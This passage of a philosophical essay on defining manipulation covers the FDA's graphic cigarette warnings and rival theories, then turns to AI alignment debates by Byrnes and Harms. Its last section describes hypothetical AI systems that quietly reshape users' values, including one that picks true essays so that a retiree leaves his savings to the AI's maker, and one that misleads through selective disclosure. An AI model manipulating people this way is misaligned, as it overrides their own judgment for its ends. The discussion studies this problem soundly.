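The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in November 2024, but lower courts have since blocked the warnings for reasons unrelated to emotion. A Texas court postponed the rule, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement on 18 August 2026 in a decision also called *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration*. Judge Willett (2026) explained that Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA probably had no authority to require eleven. A Georgia court had cancelled the whole rule in 2025 because the FDA failed to disclose important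 data during the public consultation, and that decision is under appeal. *FDA’s Graphic Warnings Rule for Cigarette Packaging Remains on Hold*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that the 2024 ruling on free speech still stands, but American packets still carry the old written warnings. No graphic warning rule has taken effect since Congress passed the law.

### Do the pictures inform people?

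One trial used the same nine pictures to test the 2012 court's contrast between emotion and information. For *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers*, Evans, Peters and colleagues (2015) recruited 293 smokers who did not intend to quit. For four weeks, the smokers received their usual brand in packets with written warnings, either alone or with pictures. Nobody called the helpline, but those who saw the pictures felt worse about smoking, and feeling worse was associated with reading the warnings more closely and finding them more believable. The pictures also helped people remember the warnings, and better memory went with greater knowledge of the risks, both at the end of the trial and a month later.

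These results suggest that fear can lead people to think more about a risk. But the warnings with pictures covered half of the front and back of the packet, while the written warnings were on the side, so some of the difference may be due to size and position. The researchers also measured feelings and close reading with one question each, at the same visit, so some smokers may have felt worse because they read the warnings closely, rather than the other way round.

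Other studies have had mixed results. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a 2015 meta-analysis of experiments, found that pictures did better than words alone on 12 of 17 outcomes, including attention, thinking and intention to quit. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021), a three-month trial with daily smokers who were not ready to quit, found that pictures prompted more thoughts of quitting but did not clearly increase concern about health. They had no effect on how many people quit or how much they smoked. *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels*, a 2023 trial with 184 Marlboro smokers, also found that pictures made no difference to how much people smoked. Mistaken or uncertain beliefs about the risks became more common in both groups during the trial.

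There is some evidence that graphic warnings on tobacco affect behaviour. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a 2021 review, includes a 2016 report by Brewer and colleagues in which smokers who received pictures were more likely to try to quit. But in a 2019 report by Brewer and colleagues, also in the review, pictures increased attention and conversation while changing almost no beliefs or attitudes.

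The D.C. Circuit wanted evidence that the pictures would reduce smoking. That demand is reasonable if the government's aim is to reduce smoking, but such evidence wouldn't show whether the pictures are manipulative, because people could quit either from a better understanding or from fear alone. Evans and colleagues' findings about reading, memory and knowledge are more relevant to the sufficiency version of the test, and they count against the charge of manipulation. Brewer and colleagues' results are harder for the FDA's defenders to answer, because they suggest that pictures may lead people to try to quit without changing what they believe.

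A defender of the pictures can reply that someone may know a fact without giving it enough weight. Rogers cited the FDA's finding that most smokers understand that smoking carries statistical risks, but many underestimate how severe those risks are or how great their own risk is. Sunstein likewise suggests that graphic warnings may correct a bias that statistics do not. A picture of diseased lungs may make a smoker take what he already knows more seriously when he reaches for a cigarette.

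### When an emotion fits the facts

This reply suggests a way to repair the System 1 test. Emotions can help people recognise reasons, as fear does when there is real danger and guilt does when they have done something wrong. Under the repaired test, influence through System 1 is manipulative only if the reaction it relies on isn't apt, meaning it doesn't fit the facts. The passenger who shouts about a real danger and the mother who makes her son ashamed of teasing are then not manipulators, but the nurse still is, because her charm is no reason to take a heart drug.

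The repair must also require that the emotion come from the facts that justify it. Sunstein describes a campaign advertisement that shows unflattering photographs of an opponent with frightening music. Even if the opponent really is dangerous and the voters' fear is justified, the advertisement still seems manipulative, because the same music would have made them afraid of a harmless candidate. A picture of diseased lungs can meet the requirement if it shows what smoking does.

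The objection is that the definition now depends mostly on the word "apt". The mother and the nurse both rely on System 1, so that can't explain why only the nurse is manipulative. Aptness also matters when people think slowly. If a daughter reasons her way to guilt over a weekend because her father has lied to her about how ill he is, her guilt doesn't fit the facts and he has manipulated her. A definition based on aptness can cover both her and the nurse's patient without mentioning either system, and it is then very close to the definitions based on faulty emotions and beliefs.

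Defenders could keep both conditions and define manipulation as influence through System 1 that relies on an inapt reaction. Most fair appeals to emotion would then no longer count as manipulation. But the System 1 condition would then only exclude people who were manipulated while thinking carefully, such as the borrower who chose Loan B, whom the test already wrongly excludes.

People also disagree about which emotions are apt. Barnhill doesn't find Lars von Trier's films manipulative, but she quotes a critic who found his *Antichrist* as "cheaply manipulative" as a television commercial. On her account, such disagreements are about whether a film makes viewers sadder than they ought to be. Some people may think that excessive sadness is the ideal response to a sad film. Measuring how viewers process the film wouldn't settle these disagreements.

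Smoking raises the same problem with higher stakes. Rogers cited a report that more than 80% of adult smokers became addicted by the age of 18, and that half of those will die early from a disease caused by tobacco. Some fear is clearly apt, but how much may depend on how a person weighs those lost years against the pleasure of smoking. The tobacco companies complained that the FDA had already made that judgment for smokers, with pictures conveying the view that the risks outweigh the pleasure.

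## Can the test stay neutral about ends?

If people can't say how frightening a cigarette packet should be without deciding how bad smoking is, a test that depends on whether emotions are apt may no longer be neutral about ends. The System 1 test would then lose much of its appeal. But a test can be neutral about several things.

Suppose a dealer sells Maria a car by sitting her in it, turning up the music and telling her that another buyer is coming. She signs before thinking it over. Someone deciding whether he manipulated her could ignore any of the following.

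- **Benefit:** whether Maria ends up better off. She may love the car, or spend years struggling to pay for it.
- **Motive:** why the dealer wanted her to buy it. He may want his commission, or he may honestly think her old car is dangerous.
- **Correctness:** whether she reached the right conclusion. She may now believe that the car is the safest in its class, and she may be right or wrong.

True beliefs, good outcomes and good intentions don't always occur together. Maria could be right that the car is safe and still be worse off because she can't afford it, even if the dealer who sold it to her meant well.

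The strict System 1 test is neutral about all of them. Maria's thinking was equally hurried whatever the dealer wanted and however the car turned out, so the verdict is the same. The aim version considers whether the dealer meant to avoid her deliberation, but not what he hoped to gain by it. Most of the rival definitions give up some neutrality. For example, Gorin's later definition and Klenk's both depend on the influencer's attitude to reasons, which is close to motive.

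If the test is neutral about ends, people have to judge their own side by the same standard as their opponents. If a health ministry and a group opposed to vaccines both use pictures of sick children to frighten parents into a quick decision, both campaigns are manipulation under the strict test. People who think one campaign saves lives and the other causes deaths can still say the first was justified.

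### Manipulating people for good reasons

In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein considers whether calling an act "manipulative" already judges it, as calling it "cruel" or "generous" does. He prefers the view that it doesn't, so people can settle whether an act is manipulative and then argue about whether it was wrong. Several cases are much easier to describe this way.

In one of Gorin's cases, a doctor uses the framing effect to help a severely depressed patient choose what her own considered judgment supports. Gorin describes the framing as a kind of proxy for the reasoning that her depression has impaired. He thinks the doctor manipulates her but does nothing wrong, not even a wrong that the benefits outweigh. The patient isn't responding properly to reasons, and the choice is a good one from her own point of view. Gorin suspects that anyone who denies that this is manipulation is assuming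 that manipulation must be wrong. The aim version of the test also counts this as manipulation, and leaves open whether the doctor has a good excuse.

Sunstein draws a similar distinction in a note about police officers who manipulate would-be kidnappers. He explains that the word "sufficiently" in his definition refers to how much the kidnappers deliberate, not to whether the police are justified. He also treats motive as a matter of justification, since he thinks the ethical objection to manipulation is stronger when the manipulator is selfish or venal.

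Philosophers disagree about why the police may manipulate a hostage taker. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, discusses Sophie Gibert's example of a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Gibert points out that nobody owes him an apology afterwards. She concludes that manipulating him was not wrong even by default, meaning it didn't need a special excuse. Parmer replies that nobody owes the man an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is plainly wrong by default. In Parmer's view, the man has forfeited his right not to be manipulated, much as he has forfeited his right to walk free.

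Parmer has the stronger argument here, but Gibert's position is coherent, which it wouldn't be if manipulation were wrong by definition. Both accept that the negotiator manipulated the man. They have the same disagreement about a basketball player who taunts her opponent for playing it safe so that he will make bad, risky plays. Gibert sees nothing wrong with this. Parmer answers that people often do criticise such tactics. He adds that the tactics can be wrong by default even if the conventions of the sport permit them, just as knocking someone out is wrong by default even though the rules of boxing permit it.

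Parmer's comparison also shows that a neutral definition need not make "manipulative" useless as a criticism. We can define locking someone up without mentioning anyone's goals and still think that whoever does it needs an excuse.

Consent can excuse a manipulator, as it did the alcoholic's wife. If a smoker asks a friend to use any trick she likes to make him stop, and she describes his next cigarette so disgustingly that he puts the packet away, she has manipulated him under the strict test, but he has no grounds for complaint. His request would be strange if "manipulate" already meant wronging someone. Sunstein quotes T. M. Wilkinson's remark that manipulation is at least consistent with autonomy if the person consented to it "in the right kind of way", and might even enhance it. If the friend only guesses that the smoker would agree, her excuse is weaker, and Sunstein suggests that it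 may be better to ask.

### Barnhill's clause about self-interest

Barnhill's definition is not neutral about benefit. It counts influence as manipulation only if it makes someone fall short of an ideal in a way that typically isn't in their self-interest, or probably isn't in the present context. She arrives at this clause through a series of invented stories about President George W. Bush. In one, his adviser Karl Rove tells him that tough-looking decisions will help him win re-election, and Bush invades Iraq for that reason. Invading a country to win an election is far too selfish, so Rove has made Bush fall short of an ideal. Yet Barnhill thinks Rove has only informed and advised Bush rather than manipulated him.

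Barnhill contrasts Rove's influence on Bush with the case of a father who makes his daughter feel so guilty that she cancels her holiday. The father weakens his daughter's concern for her own interests, while Rove strengthens Bush's concern for his. Barnhill concludes that making someone more self-interested isn't usually manipulation, even when it makes them a worse person.

Sunstein objects that her clause leaves out manipulation that does people good. A dealer might manipulate someone into buying a car they end up enjoying, and in *Defining Manipulation* he adds that someone might manipulate a person into not smoking or not drinking. He is willing to call such acts justified but still considers them manipulative.

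The objection only partly succeeds, because Barnhill's clause concerns how someone falls short, not how things turn out. On Barnhill's account, the nurse who flirts with a heart patient until he takes his pills manipulates him, although the pills are good for him. Presumably this is because basing decisions about medicine on a smile doesn't usually serve people well. Barnhill could likewise say that the dealer manipulated Maria if he sold her the car by playing on her insecurity, however much she enjoys driving it. Klenk also takes Barnhill to require that manipulation hurt the person's self-interest, which is stricter than her wording.

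Sunstein's objection is stronger when the weakness usually benefits the person who has it. Suppose Maria had promised the money to her brother, and the dealer encouraged her selfishness until she spent it on the car. Barnhill's definition would not count that as manipulation, but many people would.

The System 1 test can explain some of Barnhill's cases without mentioning self-interest. By this test, Rove doesn't manipulate Bush in the re-election story, because he gave Bush something to weigh. In another story, Rove motivates Bush, a Yale graduate, by reminding him that his likely opponent went to Princeton. Barnhill thinks this is manipulation if it arouses a hot malice that Bush can't fully control, but not if the malice is a cold and settled part of his character. She explains the difference by saying that cold malice is more likely to serve his interests. A defender of the test could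 say instead that hot emotion leaves a person less chance to deliberate.

Barnhill's last story is harder for the test. Rove is now secretly working for the opponent, and he arouses Bush's cold malice because he knows that it will put voters off. She considers this manipulation. But Bush's thinking and the trait Rove appeals to are the same as when Rove was loyal. A test that ignores both motive and benefit gives the same result in both cases, so its defender would have to say that Rove betrayed Bush without manipulating him.

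### Norms about reasoning and norms about ends

The strict test is neutral, but it counts a shouted warning as manipulation. The obvious repairs are to require "sufficient" deliberation, as Sunstein does, or to excuse influences that rely on an apt emotion. Both repairs need a standard for what is sufficient or apt, but that standard doesn't have to be a view about ends. Parmer mentions an American rule of evidence that lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if there is a serious risk that it will mislead the jury. To apply the rule, the judge needs some idea of how jurors ought to reason, but she doesn't need to decide whether the defendant is guilty.

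"Sufficient" can work in a similar way if the standard comes from the person making the choice. This fits the narrower of Gorin's two accounts of what reason is for, on which reason serves a person's own ends. To choose a car well by her own standard, Maria needs to consider the price, the running costs and whatever else she cares about. A neighbour who thinks nobody should own a car can still agree that the dealer gave her no chance to consider these things. On the wider account, which concerns what she really has reason to do, the neighbour would have to decide whether buying a car was the right choice, so the test would no longer be neutral about correctness.

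The narrow standard is harder to apply when someone's own ends are unclear. Gorin's depressed patient wants one thing now and would want another if she were well, and calling either her considered judgment already favours it. Few people would object to that in her case. But a man deciding whether to leave his religion may have no settled values, and the decision may change what he values.

Whether an emotion is apt is sometimes a question of fact. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein imagines a teenage girl who cries when her mother says she can't come to the school play. If the tears are sincere, the mother learns from them how much the play matters to her daughter, which she should consider, so the girl may not be manipulating her. If the girl is faking, she is manipulating her mother. We can tell these cases apart without deciding whether the mother should go to the play.

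Judging whether guilt is apt usually requires more than facts. When Janice's father makes her feel guilty about embezzling from her employer, we think her guilt is apt because we think embezzling is wrong. That judgment is easy, but suppose a campaigner tries to make people feel guilty about eating meat. Those who think eating meat is seriously wrong will say the guilt is apt, and those who don't may accuse the campaigner of manipulation. Finding out how the audience reasoned won't settle their disagreement. Whether fear is apt depends partly on facts, which can show how likely a danger is but not how much it matters.

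A test that requires apt emotions can stay neutral about the influencer's motive and about who benefits, but often not about what is correct. A preacher might make a thief feel well-deserved guilt because he hopes the thief will give the money to his church. The guilt is apt whatever the preacher wants, but to call it apt we have to judge that stealing is wrong.

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) avoids that judgment because, as Werner notes, it relies on the influencer's own norms. An observer needs to know only whether the campaigner thinks meat-eaters ought to feel guilty, not whether they should. Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator believes there are good reasons for the behaviour he wants to bring about. This objection seems too quick, because Noggle's norms apply to beliefs, desires and emotions. A daughter who exaggerates a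 health risk to frighten her father into seeing a doctor thinks he ought to go, but she doesn't think he ought to be that frightened. However, because Noggle's account relies on the influencer's own norms, it also doesn't count the sincere demagogue as a manipulator.

### Counsel and manipulation in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, can't easily use a person's own ends as a fixed standard, because both advice and manipulation can change those ends. They would like a very capable AI to advise people without manipulating them, but Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make a future AI with brain-like motivations safe, argues that nobody has found a principled line between the two.

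Byrnes thinks the ordinary distinction rests on a confused idea of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's and stop there, even though everyone's desires have causes, such as hunger, upbringing and what other people say. The better an AI could predict how someone would respond to each thing it might say, the less sense it would make to treat their decision as coming purely from them.

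He adds that the words partly express approval or disapproval. People tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. He notes that self-help books promise to teach readers how to influence people, not how to manipulate them. He fears that an AI with a desire not to manipulate people could gradually change their values while classifying everything it did as helpful counsel.

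The hostage negotiator case is evidence against part of this argument. People can say that he manipulated the hostage taker and be glad that he did, so the word doesn't always express disapproval. The distinction also doesn't have to depend on free will. As one reply to Byrnes points out, an AI might tell someone falsehoods or partial truths that predictably lead her to act on a mistake, to the AI's advantage, and we can describe this without mentioning free will. The System 1 test doesn't need free will either, because some influences involve deliberation and others don't, even though deliberation has causes like everything else. Byrnes's harder problem is that an AI could change what people want without giving them any false beliefs.

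Max Harms, another alignment researcher, ran into this problem when he tried to write a formula for corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let the people in charge correct it. He couldn't find a formal way to distinguish good changes to a person's values from bad ones, so as a stopgap he penalised both. In simplified form, his formula is:

score = increase in the person's power × similarity of her values

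"Power" means how far her actions shape the world to suit her values. "Similarity" compares the values she is likely to have, given how the AI behaves, with those she would be likely to have if it did nothing. It runs from 0, when the two don't overlap, to 1, when they are identical. Suppose an AI can increase her power by 10 units without affecting her values, for a score of 10 × 1 = 10. Suppose it could instead teach her something that would increase her power by 12 units but reduce the similarity to 0.7. That would score 12 × 0.7 = 8.4, so an AI that maximised the score would not teach her.

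Harms is sure the formula is wrong. He says it would discourage an AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. It might also lead the AI to make people unlearn what it had taught them. A reader pointed out that the formula would also stop the AI from protecting anyone against other manipulators. If manipulators would have changed a person's values in the AI's absence, the AI would score better by letting them do so. Harms agreed, and suggested reducing the problem by comparing the person's values with what they would be if the AI froze for only a moment.

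The choice of comparison also matters for recommender systems, which select posts or videos for users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparing users with their starting state would treat every significant change as harmful. People change without anyone manipulating them, and some changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps them informed. Other researchers therefore try to estimate how users would have changed without the recommender. But like Harms's comparison, that estimate can show only that a system changed someone, not whether it informed or manipulated her.

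Byrnes objected that Harms had understated the drawbacks of his stopgap, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant basic values, not plans. An AI could still tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there but nothing he ultimately cares about. Byrnes accepted that he may have overstated the point. But Harms also said he worries about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of facts.

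Unlike Harms's formula, a System 1 test depends on how a person's values changed. If a philosophy course and a course of hypnosis changed someone's values equally, the formula would penalise them equally, but the test would count only the hypnosis as manipulation. An AI that followed the test could teach, argue and pass on news, so the test would avoid most of the stopgap's drawbacks.

However, the test would also permit the series of facts. Suppose Edward, a retired engineer, plans to leave his savings to his grandchildren. Every evening, an AI gives him a true and well-argued essay. It has predicted how he would respond to thousands of possible essays, and it picks those most likely to make him care more about technological progress than about his family. He thinks carefully about each one, and after a year he leaves everything to the company that built the AI. None of the three versions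 of the test counts this as manipulation. The AI aimed at his reasoning, it persuaded him through that reasoning, and he had as much time as he wanted. James did something similar to Jacques, but he had to rely on a single belief he happened to know Jacques held.

True information can also lead people to worse choices when their goals stay the same. In an example adapted from another discussion among alignment researchers, a woman believes that one savings account pays 1% a year and a second pays 2%, when they actually pay 0.5% and 0.67%. An AI shows her the true rate for the second account and doesn't mention the first. She now thinks the first account pays more, so she moves her money there. Her beliefs are more accurate than before and her reasoning is sound, but her choice is worse.

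Requiring that an AI have no preference about what people end up wanting would rule out Edward's AI. Byrnes thinks this requirement fits our intuitions well, but he rejects it because a useful AI has to care whether people understand it. He wants an AI that behaves like a blunt, nerdy colleague who notices where people are confused and works out how to set them straight. A commenter replied that a sincere conspiracy theorist could behave the same way. A test that is neutral about correctness can't distinguish the two, and perhaps it shouldn't, because a conspiracy theorist who patiently explains his evidence is mistaken but isn't manipulating anyone. This is less reassuring when an AI is doing the explaining and few people can check its claims.

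Byrnes also considers asking what a person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. Counsel would move her towards that conclusion, and manipulation would move her away from it. This is a norm about reasoning, and under it Edward's AI would probably count as manipulative. But Byrnes doubts that such reflection has a definite result. Edward's conclusions, for example, might depend on which essays he read first. Byrnes also doesn't know how anyone could train an AI to be guided by such reflection. A commenter suggested combining the results of many possible paths of reflection, but conceded that people's values would have to determine which paths count.

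Someone else replied that drawing the line requires judgment, and that people can judge well enough to get a future they like, if not the one they would most want. Byrnes considers a similar idea, having an AI learn people's overall sense of which interactions are good and which are bad, but objects that an AI could gradually change that sense too. He adds that people should judge an interaction in advance rather than in hindsight, because someone who has been successfully brainwashed will be happy about it.
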